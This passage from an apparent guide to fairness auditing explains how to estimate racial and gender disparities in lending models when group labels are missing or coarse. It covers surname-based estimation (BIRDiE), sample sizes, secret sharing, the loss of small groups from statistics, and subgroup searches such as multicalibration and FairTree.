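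A shortcut is to assume that savings and ethnicity are unrelated among people in the same occupation, which produces a single estimate. When the researchers tested this on real data, the error in the impact ratio was close to zero for race in COMPAS, 0.05 for sex in the Adult data and 0.18 for sex in the German credit data. An error of 0.18 could make a lender's true ratio of 0.67 appear to be 0.85, above the 0.8 rule-of-thumb threshold. The COMPAS test had the smallest error but was also the least realistic, because its "public" data included the defendants' risk scores, which censuses don't record.

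The ranges were sometimes more useful than these estimates. In a simplified version of the Adult data, every possible impact ratio was below 0.8, so an auditor could have flagged a disparity without knowing anyone's sex.

Searching for combined tables soon becomes impractical. With 100 trial values for each unknown quantity, three yes/no columns require 10,000 tables, and five can require 10³⁶. A lender with a fixed cut-off can compare two groups' approval rates without this search. It needs only the number of approvals in each occupation, and can then use the same limits as for districts. A harder problem is that public statistics describe the general population, and nurses who apply for a loan may differ from nurses in general.

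### Using surnames to correct the estimate

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* proposes BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), a correction that starts from BISG probabilities. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to approval among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. BIRDiE instead assumes that surname makes no difference to approval among people of the same race and neighbourhood. Surname then serves as an instrument, meaning it carries information about race but has no separate link to the decision.

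Suppose 100 applicants called Ames and 100 called Bell live in one neighbourhood. BISG gives each Ames an 80% probability of belonging to the minority and each Bell a 20% probability. The lender approves 44% of the Ameses and 56% of the Bells. If m is the minority's approval rate and M the majority's:

0.8m + 0.2M = 0.44

0.2m + 0.8M = 0.56

The only solution is m = 40% and M = 60%, a gap of 20 points. Weighting would give 46.4% and 53.6%, a gap of 7.2 points, because it mixes some of each group's approvals into the other's rate.

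Real data contain thousands of surnames, which give far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE estimates the approval rates that best fit these equations, keeping each rate between 0% and 100%. One version also uses data from other areas when estimating rates for areas with few applicants.

The researchers tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters whose race was on record. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and assigning each voter to the most likely group gave 32.5. Two versions of BIRDiE gave 47.9 and 48.5, with errors about 80% smaller than that of weighting. The slower version took 23 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is not an obstacle.

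Party registration suits the method, because a surname is unlikely to affect someone's politics once race and neighbourhood are known. Lending may be different. Suppose a loan officer dislikes the name Ames, and approves 44% of Ameses and 56% of Bells whatever their race. The approval rates by surname are the same as before, so BIRDiE would again report a gap of 20 points. But the true gap in this case is 7 points, which weighting estimates correctly. From these data alone, the auditor cannot tell which situation applies.

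A model that never receives names cannot discriminate based on them, but within a broad category such as Asian, surnames can still be linked to its decisions through country of origin. Researchers suggest grouping surnames by origin, adding these groups to the model that estimates the disparity, and checking how much the estimate changes. If the problem is with addresses instead, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* suggests estimating race from surnames alone. With enough data, this still gives the correct disparity, but with a larger margin of error.

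### The false precision of single labels

An auditor who runs a regression on estimated race must either use each person's group probabilities or assign each person a single label. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows that single labels can make both the estimate and its margin of error misleading. One simulation had 8,000 people in four groups, with accurate probabilities for each person. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The table shows how often it did over 400 repetitions, for the hardest group comparison to estimate.

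| What the regression used | Width of the interval, relative to full probabilities | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 100% | 95% |
| Probabilities rounded to steps of 0.2 | 93% | 91% |
| Probabilities of the two likeliest groups | 83% | 68% |
| A label only if its probability reached 60% | 82% | 53% |
| The likeliest group | 61% | 1% |

Single labels hide the uncertainty in the probabilities behind them, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval shrinks while the bias stays the same. Kurbucz shows how to estimate the resulting error using only the probabilities and outcomes, so an auditor can check for it before publishing.

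Keeping the probabilities doesn't always help. Kurbucz audited turnout among 464,700 registered voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using only surnames to estimate race. The figures are turnout gaps relative to white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations.

| Group | Reported race | Probabilities | Single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
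| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The probabilities gave much better results for Hispanic and Asian voters but barely showed the gap for Black voters. The approach can fail badly if the columns used to guess race are related to the outcome independently of race. In the Adult data, Kurbucz estimated race partly from occupation and capital gains, which are related to income. For one combination of racial groups, the estimated income gap was about seven times the true one.

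### How many people to ask

A lender can avoid many of these problems by asking a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity. The sample has to be large enough to measure the gap:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁) ÷ n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂) ÷ n₂]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with labels. The table assumes approval rates of 60% and 40%, as in our example, and that 30% of the people contacted reply.

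| Minority's share of applicants | Margin of error | Replies needed | Minority members among them | People to contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±10 points | 580 | 115 | 1,900 |
| 20% | ±5 points | 2,300 | 460 | 7,700 |
| 1% | ±10 points | 9,300 | 93 | 31,000 |

The larger lender mentioned earlier, with 50,000 applications, could manage all three surveys, but the smallest group is expensive to reach. Estimated labels can reduce the cost. Suppose the lender uses them to list 1,000 applicants who seem likely to belong to the 1% group, and 400 of them do. About 250 replies from this list would include 100 members. The lender would still need replies from applicants outside the list, each weighted to represent more people, to account for group members who aren't on it.

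A small survey can also correct an estimate for the whole loan book. In the earlier example with errors linked to address, estimated labels gave a gap of 32.5 points. Suppose the gap among people who replied to the survey is 31 points with estimated labels and 19 with their own answers. The auditor can subtract the 12-point difference from 32.5, which gives 20.5, close to the true gap of 20. If the estimated labels are fairly accurate, the corrected estimate has a smaller margin of error than the survey alone. The correction relies on the replies, so it cannot remove the bias that arises when refused minority applicants are less likely to answer.

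Using true labels to improve the probabilities is less reliable. When Kurbucz tried this on the Adult data, almost nothing changed, because the probabilities were already accurate and the problem was in the columns used to produce them. On a dataset of forest types, it made the probabilities much more accurate but the final estimate of the gap worse. An auditor who has true labels should therefore check that estimate as well as the probabilities.

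### Letting someone else hold the labels

Some applicants might trust an independent organisation more than they trust the lender. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes several roles for such a third party. It could hold the labels and test the lender's decisions, or give the lender only general facts, such as how strongly postcode correlates with race. It could also prepare anonymised data for training. The paper's example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which provides data and facilities to test face recognition for bias. That agency can test many companies' systems on the same photographs, but a lender's third party would need labels for that lender's own applicants.

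The arrangement has legal and administrative costs and adds another place where data could leak. Some people will not trust the third party either, and low response rates would make its figures unreliable. The lender cannot check the labels, so it may struggle to tell whether an odd result comes from its model or from a mistake in matching records. In the EU, a lender that relies on Article 4a may not be allowed to share labels.

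Computing on encrypted data reduces the need for trust. In secret sharing, an applicant's device splits the answer (1 for minority, 0 for majority) into two random-looking numbers. It sends one to the lender and the other to, for example, a university. The last three digits of the two numbers' sum give the answer.

| Approved applicant | Lender's number | University's number | Last three digits of the sum |
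|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 359 | 001 |
| 2 | 115 | 885 | 000 |
| 3 | 870 | 131 | 001 |
| Total | 1,627 | 1,375 | 002 |

The lender and the university exchange only their totals. They learn that two of the three approved applicants belong to the minority, but not which two.

Employers in Boston have used this kind of method to measure the city's gender pay gap without showing anyone else their payrolls. Meta also used this kind of method in 2022, when it began asking some US Instagram users about their race through the polling company YouGov. The answers were split between outside institutions so that Meta could not see any individual's reply.

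Encryption protects the answers people give, but the audit still lacks data on those who refuse to answer. The protection also fails if the organisations secretly pool their numbers. Even accurate totals can expose people in small groups. If a group has only three applicants and the lender refused all of them, publishing the group's approval rate reveals that each was refused.

### Methods that need no labels

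When nobody has group labels, an auditor can still learn something from complaints. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) assumes that the people who complain about a biased model mostly belong to the same group. Suppose postcode and first language are related across all applicants only because both depend on ethnicity. That relationship should disappear among complainants of one ethnicity, and its disappearance suggests that both columns are proxy features. This could help an auditor decide which columns to examine, but it doesn't provide an approval rate for any group.

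Other methods try to train a fairer model without group labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do badly for a small group and still have a low average error. Distributionally robust optimisation repeatedly gives more weight to the people for whom the model's errors are largest. Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second model to find regions of the data where the first model makes many mistakes, and gives those regions more weight. Blind Pareto Fairness aims to protect every possible group above a minimum size.

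These methods can help people with combinations of attributes that nobody thought to list, but they target the people for whom the model makes large errors, and those people may not be disadvantaged. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that the worst-served people may be outliers or have incorrect data. It also reports mixed evidence on whether improving results for the worst-served group narrows the gaps between demographic groups. If a method protects only groups above a minimum size, such as 10% of applicants, it guarantees nothing to a group of 1%.

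These training methods cannot replace an audit, because they change the model without measuring who is harmed. Suppose the lender retrains its model and the error rate among the worst-served fifth of borrowers falls from 40% to 30%. Those borrowers might be mostly self-employed people of every ethnicity, and the minority's approval rate might still be 40%, but the lender would have no way of knowing. The training also cannot respond to creditworthy applicants whom the lender wrongly refused, because the lender has no repayment records for them.

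## How do marginalised groups disappear from the data and the statistics?

A small group can drop out of an audit without anyone deciding to exclude it, even when the auditor has accurate group labels. For example, if a community made up 1% of the adults in the larger lender's area and its members applied as often as everyone else, they would account for 500 of the lender's 50,000 applications.

| What happens | Members left |
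|---|---|
| The community applies as often as everyone else | 500 |
| The online form rejects people without a fixed address | 300 |
| Some members find no suitable ethnic category and tick "other" | 240 |
| The lender deletes rows with missing values, which are common among people with short credit histories | 150 |
| The auditor tests the model on a random fifth of the data | 30 |
| The auditor reports only groups of at least 50 | 0 |

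These numbers are invented, but researchers have documented most of the steps in real datasets.

### Categories that leave people out

Marginalised groups often start to disappear from the data because of the codes used for gender and race. The Adult and COMPAS codes below come from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025), and the Mastercard codes come from The Alan Turing Institute.

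| Dataset | Sex or gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Female, male | White, Black, Asian-Pacific-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo, Other |
| COMPAS | Female, male | African-American, Caucasian, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, Other |
| Folktables | Female, male | Nine numbered codes |
| Synthetic Mastercard data | Female, male, unspecified | White, Hispanic, Black, Asian, Middle Eastern, Native Indian, not given |

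None of the four datasets has a code for non-binary people, and "unspecified" in the Mastercard data could mix them with people who preferred not to answer. Adult's race column has no Hispanic code, so Hispanic people are spread across its five categories. Only the Mastercard data have a separate category for Middle Eastern people, whom US statistics have long counted as white. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) points out that such categories mostly come from censuses and other bureaucratic processes, and urges researchers to question them before using them.

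Researchers often merge the few codes they have. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reduces the nine race codes in Folktables to "Caucasian" and "Other", and *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) codes race as white or non-white in all three of its datasets. Merging can hide a low approval rate in one group. Suppose the first lender's 200 minority applicants come from two communities of 100 people. The lender approves 60% of one community, the same as the majority, and 20% of the other. The merged approval rate is 40% and the impact ratio is 0.67, but the second community's ratio is 0.33.

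Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, found such differences in 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Patients could choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a specific one, such as "Asian – Chinese", which gave four broad groups and 26 specific ones. They tested models that predict hospital admission, critical outcomes (death or a transfer to intensive care) and return visits within three days. For every outcome, every broad group contained at least one specific group whose false-positive rate differed significantly from the broad group's overall rate. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's scheme counts as white, got worse predictions than white patients overall for all three outcomes. On several measures, performance varied more among the specific Asian groups than among the four broad groups.

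The data come from one hospital, and 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients gave only the broad category, so the study may have missed other differences.

Merging groups may do less harm in training than in an audit. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) compares models trained with Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two groups and as more than ten. It always measures the gaps between the most specific groups. Training with the most specific labels did not always produce the smallest gaps. A lender could therefore have a good reason to merge groups when training a model and still need to separate them when auditing it.

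### Missing values and minimum sizes

People can disappear from a group's statistics when their membership of the group isn't recorded. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes a study of medical records from 56 healthcare institutions. The institutions used ten different schemes for race and ethnicity, and this information was often missing, particularly for Hispanic patients. Deleting every row with a missing value from such data would remove a larger share of Hispanic patients than of others. Filling the gap with "unknown" would keep those patients in the data but leave them out of the results for Hispanic patients. Gaps in other columns can also cause problems. For example, a lender that replaces a missing length of credit history with the median makes a newcomer appear to have a credit history of typical length.

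Minimum group sizes can then remove groups that are still in the data, and some audit laws let companies leave small groups out. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, which aims to include more identities, still kept only groups with at least 300 people and at least 30 with each outcome.

*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimates how high a patient's risk of death had to be before a hospital admitted them. The threshold was 0.8% for Asian patients and 0.3% to 0.4% for Black, white and Hispanic patients. The analysis omits Native American patients because there were too few of them, and patients recorded as "Other" because the category was too vague. Both reasons are sound and the paper states them openly, but readers cannot tell from the analysis whether Native American patients also faced a high threshold.

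### What 142 publications did

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 142 publications on fair classification from 2014 to mid-2021, which used 36 tabular datasets in 280 experiments. It compared the attributes in these datasets with a list of protected attributes taken from human rights declarations and anti-discrimination laws. No dataset recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used these as protected attributes. Socio-economic status was more often available, but researchers frequently ignored it.

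The researchers looked closely at COMPAS. Of the 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough detail to show how they had treated its six race categories:

| Treatment of race | Publications |
|---|---|
| Deleted some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six | 1 |

In 53 of the 59 publications, only two groups remained, most often African-American and Caucasian defendants. Asian and Native American defendants appeared as separate groups only in the publication that kept all six categories. Few papers describe such choices and even fewer justify them. Simson and colleagues note that *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) had already reported this problem.

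Some papers also used an attribute their data did not contain. Ten of the 22 publications on the German credit data reported extracting sex or gender from a column that cannot provide it. This mistake probably also affects later gender results on the same data, including those in Serban's thesis and the first study by Cornacchia and colleagues.

Simson and colleagues used data on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls to test whether preparation choices affect results. Nine publications had prepared these data in seven ways. Most treated age as the protected attribute but divided it at different points, while others used job or marital status. The researchers trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by accuracy (measured by F1 score) and by fairness (the gap in true-positive rates). They then compared the rankings across versions using rank correlation, where 1 means complete agreement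 and 0 means no relationship.

The average correlation was 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.04 for fairness. One model was the second fairest in one version and the second least fair in another. Some of this is unsurprising, since a model can treat age groups equally but married and single people unequally. The experiment does not measure how much deleting racial groups changed the published results for COMPAS, but it does show that which model is fairest can depend on choices that many papers never report.

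### Has practice changed since?

Simson and colleagues checked papers from two 2023 conferences and found much the same pattern. Adult was still the most popular dataset, followed by the more recent Folktables and then COMPAS. A few experiments considered disability, property or sexual orientation, but none considered religion.

Later papers suggest little has changed. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies still commonly rely on Adult, COMPAS and German credit. The team released software that prepares 44 datasets in a documented way, which makes the choices visible. But nearly 60% of the datasets come from the US. The software's two-group versions also merge sensitive values into a majority and a minority by default, because some fairness algorithms cannot handle more than two groups.

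*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) uses only gender, age and race as sensitive features in its 120 census tasks, although the underlying survey also records several kinds of disability. All this evidence is about research, and companies may do better or worse.

### How much 40 people can reveal

Researchers have a real statistical reason to worry about small groups. Suppose a lender approves 16 of the 40 applicants from one group, or 40%:

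Margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40) = 15 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 25% to 55%. The lender has records of all 40 applicants, so there is no uncertainty about its past decisions. But an auditor usually also wants to know how the model would treat similar applicants in future, and for that purpose the 40 are only a sample.

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Five race codes, two sexes, four age bands and two disability codes make 80 cells, or an average of about 12 people per cell in a sample of 1,000. The margin of error for a cell of that size is about 28 percentage points. In practice the cells are uneven, and some are much smaller. If 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic group, half of those are women, a quarter of those women are over 60 and a tenth of those are disabled, the expected number of disabled women over 60 from that group in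 the sample is 0.6. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reaches 2,592 subgroups with a plausible list of attributes for Europe that does not even include age.

Testing 80 cells at the 5% level would also produce about four false alarms. The standard Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This prevents most false alarms but can hide real harm. Suppose the model approves 60% of applicants in general but only 40% of those in one cell of 12 people, and the auditor tests for unusually few approvals.

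| Test | Approvals needed for a flag | Chance of detecting the 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each cell | 3 or fewer | 23% |
| Bonferroni correction for 80 cells | 1 or none | 2% |

An audit that finds no disparity in such a cell therefore provides almost no evidence that the model treats that group fairly. Even the 80 cells cover only the combinations that someone thought to list.

Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a model refuses 90% of people, as a selective employer's might, refusing every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. They also tested a common rule that flags any approval gap above 10 percentage points. In the Adult and COMPAS data, the rule flagged small groups whose gaps could easily have been due to chance. In Adult, it also missed a smaller gap in a large group, for which the evidence was strong.

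Another approach multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population and limits the result. As Himmelreich and colleagues point out, if the limit is one percentage point, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a 100-point gap would pass. The rule also discourages lenders from collecting more data on a small group, because a 70-point gap counts as 0.7 points when the group is 1% of the data but as 14 points when it is 20%.

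They also consider who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose a model must approve at least 70% of the creditworthy applicants in every group, and it approves 30 of 40 (75%) in one group. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 64% to 86%. An "optimist" passes the model because the data do not prove that it falls short, while a "pessimist" fails it because the data do not prove that it meets the standard. With 1,000 applicants and the same approval rate, both would pass it.

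Under the optimist's rule, a lender benefits from knowing little about small groups. The pessimist's rule gives the lender a reason to collect more data, but hardly any model would pass with 80 cells. It seems more sensible to allow "not enough evidence" as a third result, and to state how large a gap the audit could have detected.

### What the remedies assume

The most direct remedy is oversampling, the heavier sampling of small groups described earlier. It assumes that the lender can identify members of these groups and that the members it reaches resemble those it does not. In machine learning, "oversampling" can also mean copying existing rows. Copying may increase a group's influence on the model, but it adds no new information about the group. Copying the rows of 12 people to make 120 would reduce the calculated margin of error from 28 points to 9, but the real margin would still be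 28.

Pooling several years of data is cheaper. Five years with 12 applicants each give 60 people and a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but the pooled rate is reliable only if the lender treated the group the same way throughout. If the lender approved 24 of 48 applicants over four years and then 1 of 12 under a new model, the pooled approval rate of 42% would hide the drop from 50% to 8%.

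Statistical models can borrow strength from other groups by pulling an unreliable rate towards the average. A simple version is:

Adjusted rate = (approved members + k × overall approval rate) ÷ (members + k)

Here k controls how much weight the overall rate gets. With k = 20 and an overall rate of 56%, the estimated approval rate for a group with 3 approvals among 12 members rises from 25% to 44%, while the estimate for a group with 300 approvals among 1,200 hardly changes. The method assumes that a small group resembles the others unless there is strong evidence otherwise, which may be false for the group the auditor is worried about. Ferrara and colleagues' test for small groups assumes less. By default it in effect adds one approved and one refused member, which gives 29% for the group of 12, but they acknowledge that this is still an assumption.

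A regression can also pool data across groups by estimating separate effects for race, sex, age and disability. This requires 10 numbers instead of 80 separate rates. But it assumes that disability has the same effect for everyone, so it could miss a model that fails only disabled Black women. Terms added for such combinations would again have to be estimated from too little data.

Simson and colleagues recommend reporting intervals, which requires fewer assumptions than these models. However, an ordinary interval covers only sampling error, so it will be too narrow if the group labels are guesses or if refused applicants were less likely to answer a survey.

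### Missing people or biased outcomes?

Having too few members of a group in the training data may matter less than having wrong outcomes for them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, published in July 2025, researchers used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's good outcomes to bad ones, as if a lender had recorded repaid loans as defaults. They left the test data intact and repeated each experiment ten times. These are the average gaps in true-positive rates, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data:

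| Dataset and attribute | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of good outcomes changed | All good outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |

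Removing 80% of the group made little difference, probably because a model trained mostly on one group can still work for another if the features predict the outcome in the same way for both. Changing 20% of the good outcomes widened the gap in five of the six rows, although only the two increases in Adult were statistically significant. Biased outcomes train the model on false information about the group, and they generally did the most damage where the other columns predicted group membership well.

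When 20% of the good outcomes were wrong, leaving the group out of training usually gave a smaller gap than including it. But most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The study provides less evidence about very small groups. Women make up about a third of the Adult data, so thousands remain even after 80% are removed. The researchers also reduced every attribute to two groups, and a result for "Other" may not hold for each community within it. Movva and colleagues found that the relationship between symptoms and outcomes varied between specific groups, and missing training data should matter most when such relationships vary. There is also no common scale for comparing the effects of removing people with those of altering outcomes.

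The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise saving scarce data on disadvantaged groups for testing rather than training. This is good advice for an audit, because an auditor cannot measure how a model treats a group that is missing from the test data, even though the model may cope with a group it was not trained on. The auditor also needs to check the outcomes recorded in the test data, because error rates cannot reveal bias in those outcomes.

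### Visibility and privacy

More detailed data can also put small groups at risk. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) examine the risks that collecting and using demographic data pose to individuals and communities. For example, a leaked list of transgender applicants could expose people who had told only the lender.

Withholding the figures for a tiny group may not protect its members. Suppose the lender publishes totals of 1,000 applicants and 560 approvals, and the figures for all the other groups add up to 997 applicants and 560 approvals. Anyone can subtract and learn that the lender refused all three people in the missing group. The lender could prevent this by withholding a second group's figures too, but if it chooses the next smallest group, another small group disappears from the statistics. Adding random errors to the counts can also obscure small groups. An error of three approvals changes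 the approval rate by 0.4 percentage points in a group of 800 people, but by 25 points in a group of 12.

With only 12 people in the group, an auditor can instead read every file, compare each refusal with approved applicants whose finances were similar, and describe any problem without publishing a rate. Simson and colleagues suggest collecting more data through campaigns that ask people to donate it, reach them through trusted organisations and obtain meaningful consent. Those organisations could also ask members whether they want separate figures. If members don't want them, the auditor should state that the audit did not assess the group, instead of adding its members to "other".

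## How can an audit find harmed subgroups that nobody named beforehand?

Suppose a model scores 400 applicants, 100 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and approves only the Black men and white women.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can refuse every Black woman and every white man, yet an auditor who compares its decisions by race and then by sex would find no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

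It also happens in real data. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), the same team trained models on four datasets to have similar false-positive rates across the groups within each protected attribute, taking one attribute at a time. On three of the datasets, these models had considerably larger subgroup gaps than models trained to avoid them. The exception was a dataset of law students, where equalising the rates for single attributes was nearly enough to avoid subgroup gaps.

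### Subgroup fairness and multicalibration

Kearns and colleagues ask for fairness across a large collection of groups, G. For approval rates, a model satisfies subgroup fairness if, for every group g in G:

P(person is in g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | person is in g)| ≤ γ

Here γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. In the example, Black women are a quarter of applicants and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For false-positive rates, the violation is the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of all applicants who are in the group and would not repay.

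Weighting by group size gives small groups little protection, as Himmelreich and colleagues objected. Kearns and colleagues weight by size because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny group's rate. G also cannot contain every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set it misclassifies. They therefore limit G to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe, such as "women over 60".

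Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply a similar idea to scores. Their criterion, multicalibration, requires approximate calibration within every group:

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, person is in g) − s| ≤ ε, for every group g in G and every score s

Multicalibration requires a model's scores to be calibrated within every group in a collection G, with exceptions allowed for a small share of each group. Suppose 100 minority applicants all get a repayment score of 0.5, and 50 of them repay. The score is calibrated for the minority as a whole. But if the 50 with savings all repay and the 50 without savings all default, the model has badly underrated those with savings. Multicalibration would catch this if G included minority applicants with savings.

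A lender can correct such a model by finding a group in which people with the same score have an average outcome that differs from that score, shifting their scores by the difference, and repeating until no such group remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this process ends after a limited number of corrections and reduces accuracy very little.

They prefer calibration to equal error rates because error rates can differ between groups even when predictions are as good as possible. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, and it rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. Both forecasts are accurate, but on dry days the first city still had a forecast of 80%, compared with 20% in the second.

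### Turning the search into a prediction problem

If a group is defined by requiring a yes, requiring a no or ignoring each column, 20 yes/no columns give about 3.5 billion groups. Kearns and colleagues show that the main obstacle to auditing them is computing time rather than data. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can always find an unfair group in a reasonable time, even if the audit covers only groups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

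They prove this by showing that finding an unfair group is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than guessing. In the example, the rule "approve Black men and refuse everyone else" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly, while guessing would get 50%. Finding such rules is hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often manage it on real data. An auditor can use those methods to search for groups with low approval rates:

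1. Calculate the overall approval rate, here 0.5.
2. Give each person a value equal to that rate minus their own decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). Each refused person gets +0.5 and each approved person −0.5.
3. Train a model to predict these values from the protected attributes.
4. Put everyone with a positive prediction into a group.
5. Add up the group's actual values and divide by the total number of applicants. The result is the group's violation, which the auditor compares with γ.

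Reversing the signs in step 2 finds groups with high approval rates. To train a fairer model, the lender would add a penalty for the group found, retrain and search again.

Kearns and colleagues use linear regression for step 3. It would find nothing in their own example, just as logistic regression would find nothing in the Ash and Birch data. A decision tree that split by race and then by sex would put the Black women and white men in one group of 200 with a violation of 0.25.

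A search that finds no harmed subgroups does not show that a model is fair. To check their search, Kearns and colleagues directly tested 400 groups in data about US communities, using only two protected attributes. Before any correction, 61% of the groups had violations above 0.02, which is equivalent to a 20-percentage-point gap for a group making up a tenth of the population. After about 1,300 rounds of searching and retraining, every violation was below 0.0028. The search had worked in this case, but a direct check is feasible only with a few attributes.

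### Practical search methods

An auditor has to decide which columns can define a group. Protected attributes alone are enough to define a subgroup such as Black women, but adding other columns may reveal a problem among, say, recent immigrants with short credit histories. If the search includes those columns, looking for prediction errors makes more sense than looking for low approval rates, which would mainly show that the lender refuses people with low incomes.

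Frequent-pattern search goes through the combinations systematically. The auditor divides numerical columns into bands and sets a minimum group size. The program drops any value that too few people have, combines the remaining values in pairs, drops the rare pairs and moves on to threes. If there are too few renters under 25, it can also skip every longer combination that includes them. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) ranks the remaining groups by divergence:

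Divergence = average outcome in the group − average outcome in the whole dataset

The "outcome" can be an error rate. In the paper's law school example, the minimum size is 0.5% of the data. That would be 250 people for the lender with 50,000 applications, but only five for the lender with 1,000. A lower minimum makes the search much slower. *Divisi* (2025) speeds up the search by starting from a sample of records, but it tends to miss more of the highest-ranked groups when the minimum size is small.

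Scan statistics look for the group whose results differ most convincingly from what one would expect. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, search within a protected class as follows:

1. Choose the class, such as Black defendants, and a measure, such as the false-positive rate.
2. Estimate the result for each member if membership made no difference, using non-members with similar records.
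3. Start with a random subgroup, defined by a set of permitted values in each column.
4. Take one column and sort its values by how far actual results differ from expected ones. Keep the set of values that gives the subgroup the highest score. Sorting means that a column with ten values requires about ten checks instead of 1,023.
5. Repeat with the other columns until the score stops rising, then restart from other random subgroups and keep the best result.

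The score is a log-likelihood ratio:

Score = log[P(results | the subgroup differs from expectation) ÷ P(results | it does not)]

A subgroup's score rises with both the number of people in it and the gap between its expected and actual false-positive rates. If the expected rate is 20% and the actual rate is 40%, a subgroup of 40 people scores 4.2 and a subgroup of 10 scores 1.0.

Decision trees can also find groups by splitting people according to the model's errors. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, calculates each person's error (prediction minus actual outcome), sorts people by a column such as age, and keeps a running total:

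W = sum of (error − average error) for the people so far ÷ (standard deviation of errors × √n)

W stays fairly close to zero if errors are unrelated to age, but moves away from zero if the model consistently underestimates young people. For a single column, a distance from zero above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. The program splits the data where W is furthest from zero and repeats the process in each part, using a stricter threshold when it tests several columns. A similar test on squared errors finds groups whose predictions are right on average but less reliable.

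Clustering needs no rule to define a group. It puts people with similar records or errors together, and the auditor then compares the clusters.

### What the searches find

Debelak used simulated essay scores from 1 to 4 to compare FairTree with SliceLine, an earlier program that looks for groups with large errors. The table shows how often each method reported a problem.

| Simulated data | FairTree | SliceLine |
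|---|---|---|
| No real difference, 100 records | 2% | 94% |
| No real difference, 1,000 records | 5% | 3% |
| Average error differs by 0.25 for 50 of 500 people | 32% | 5% |
| Average error differs by 0.5 for 50 of 500 people | 94% | 11% |
| Scores too low only for boys writing on one topic, 800 records | 100% | 49% |

These SliceLine results use a more sensitive setting, because the default found nothing in any of the simulations. FairTree did much better, but Debelak designed both the method and the test, and SliceLine does not account for the direction of errors. FairTree also flagged the wrong column in about a third of simulations in which gender and essay topic were correlated. Because it tests one column at a time, it would miss the opening example, where errors cancel out within each race and each sex.

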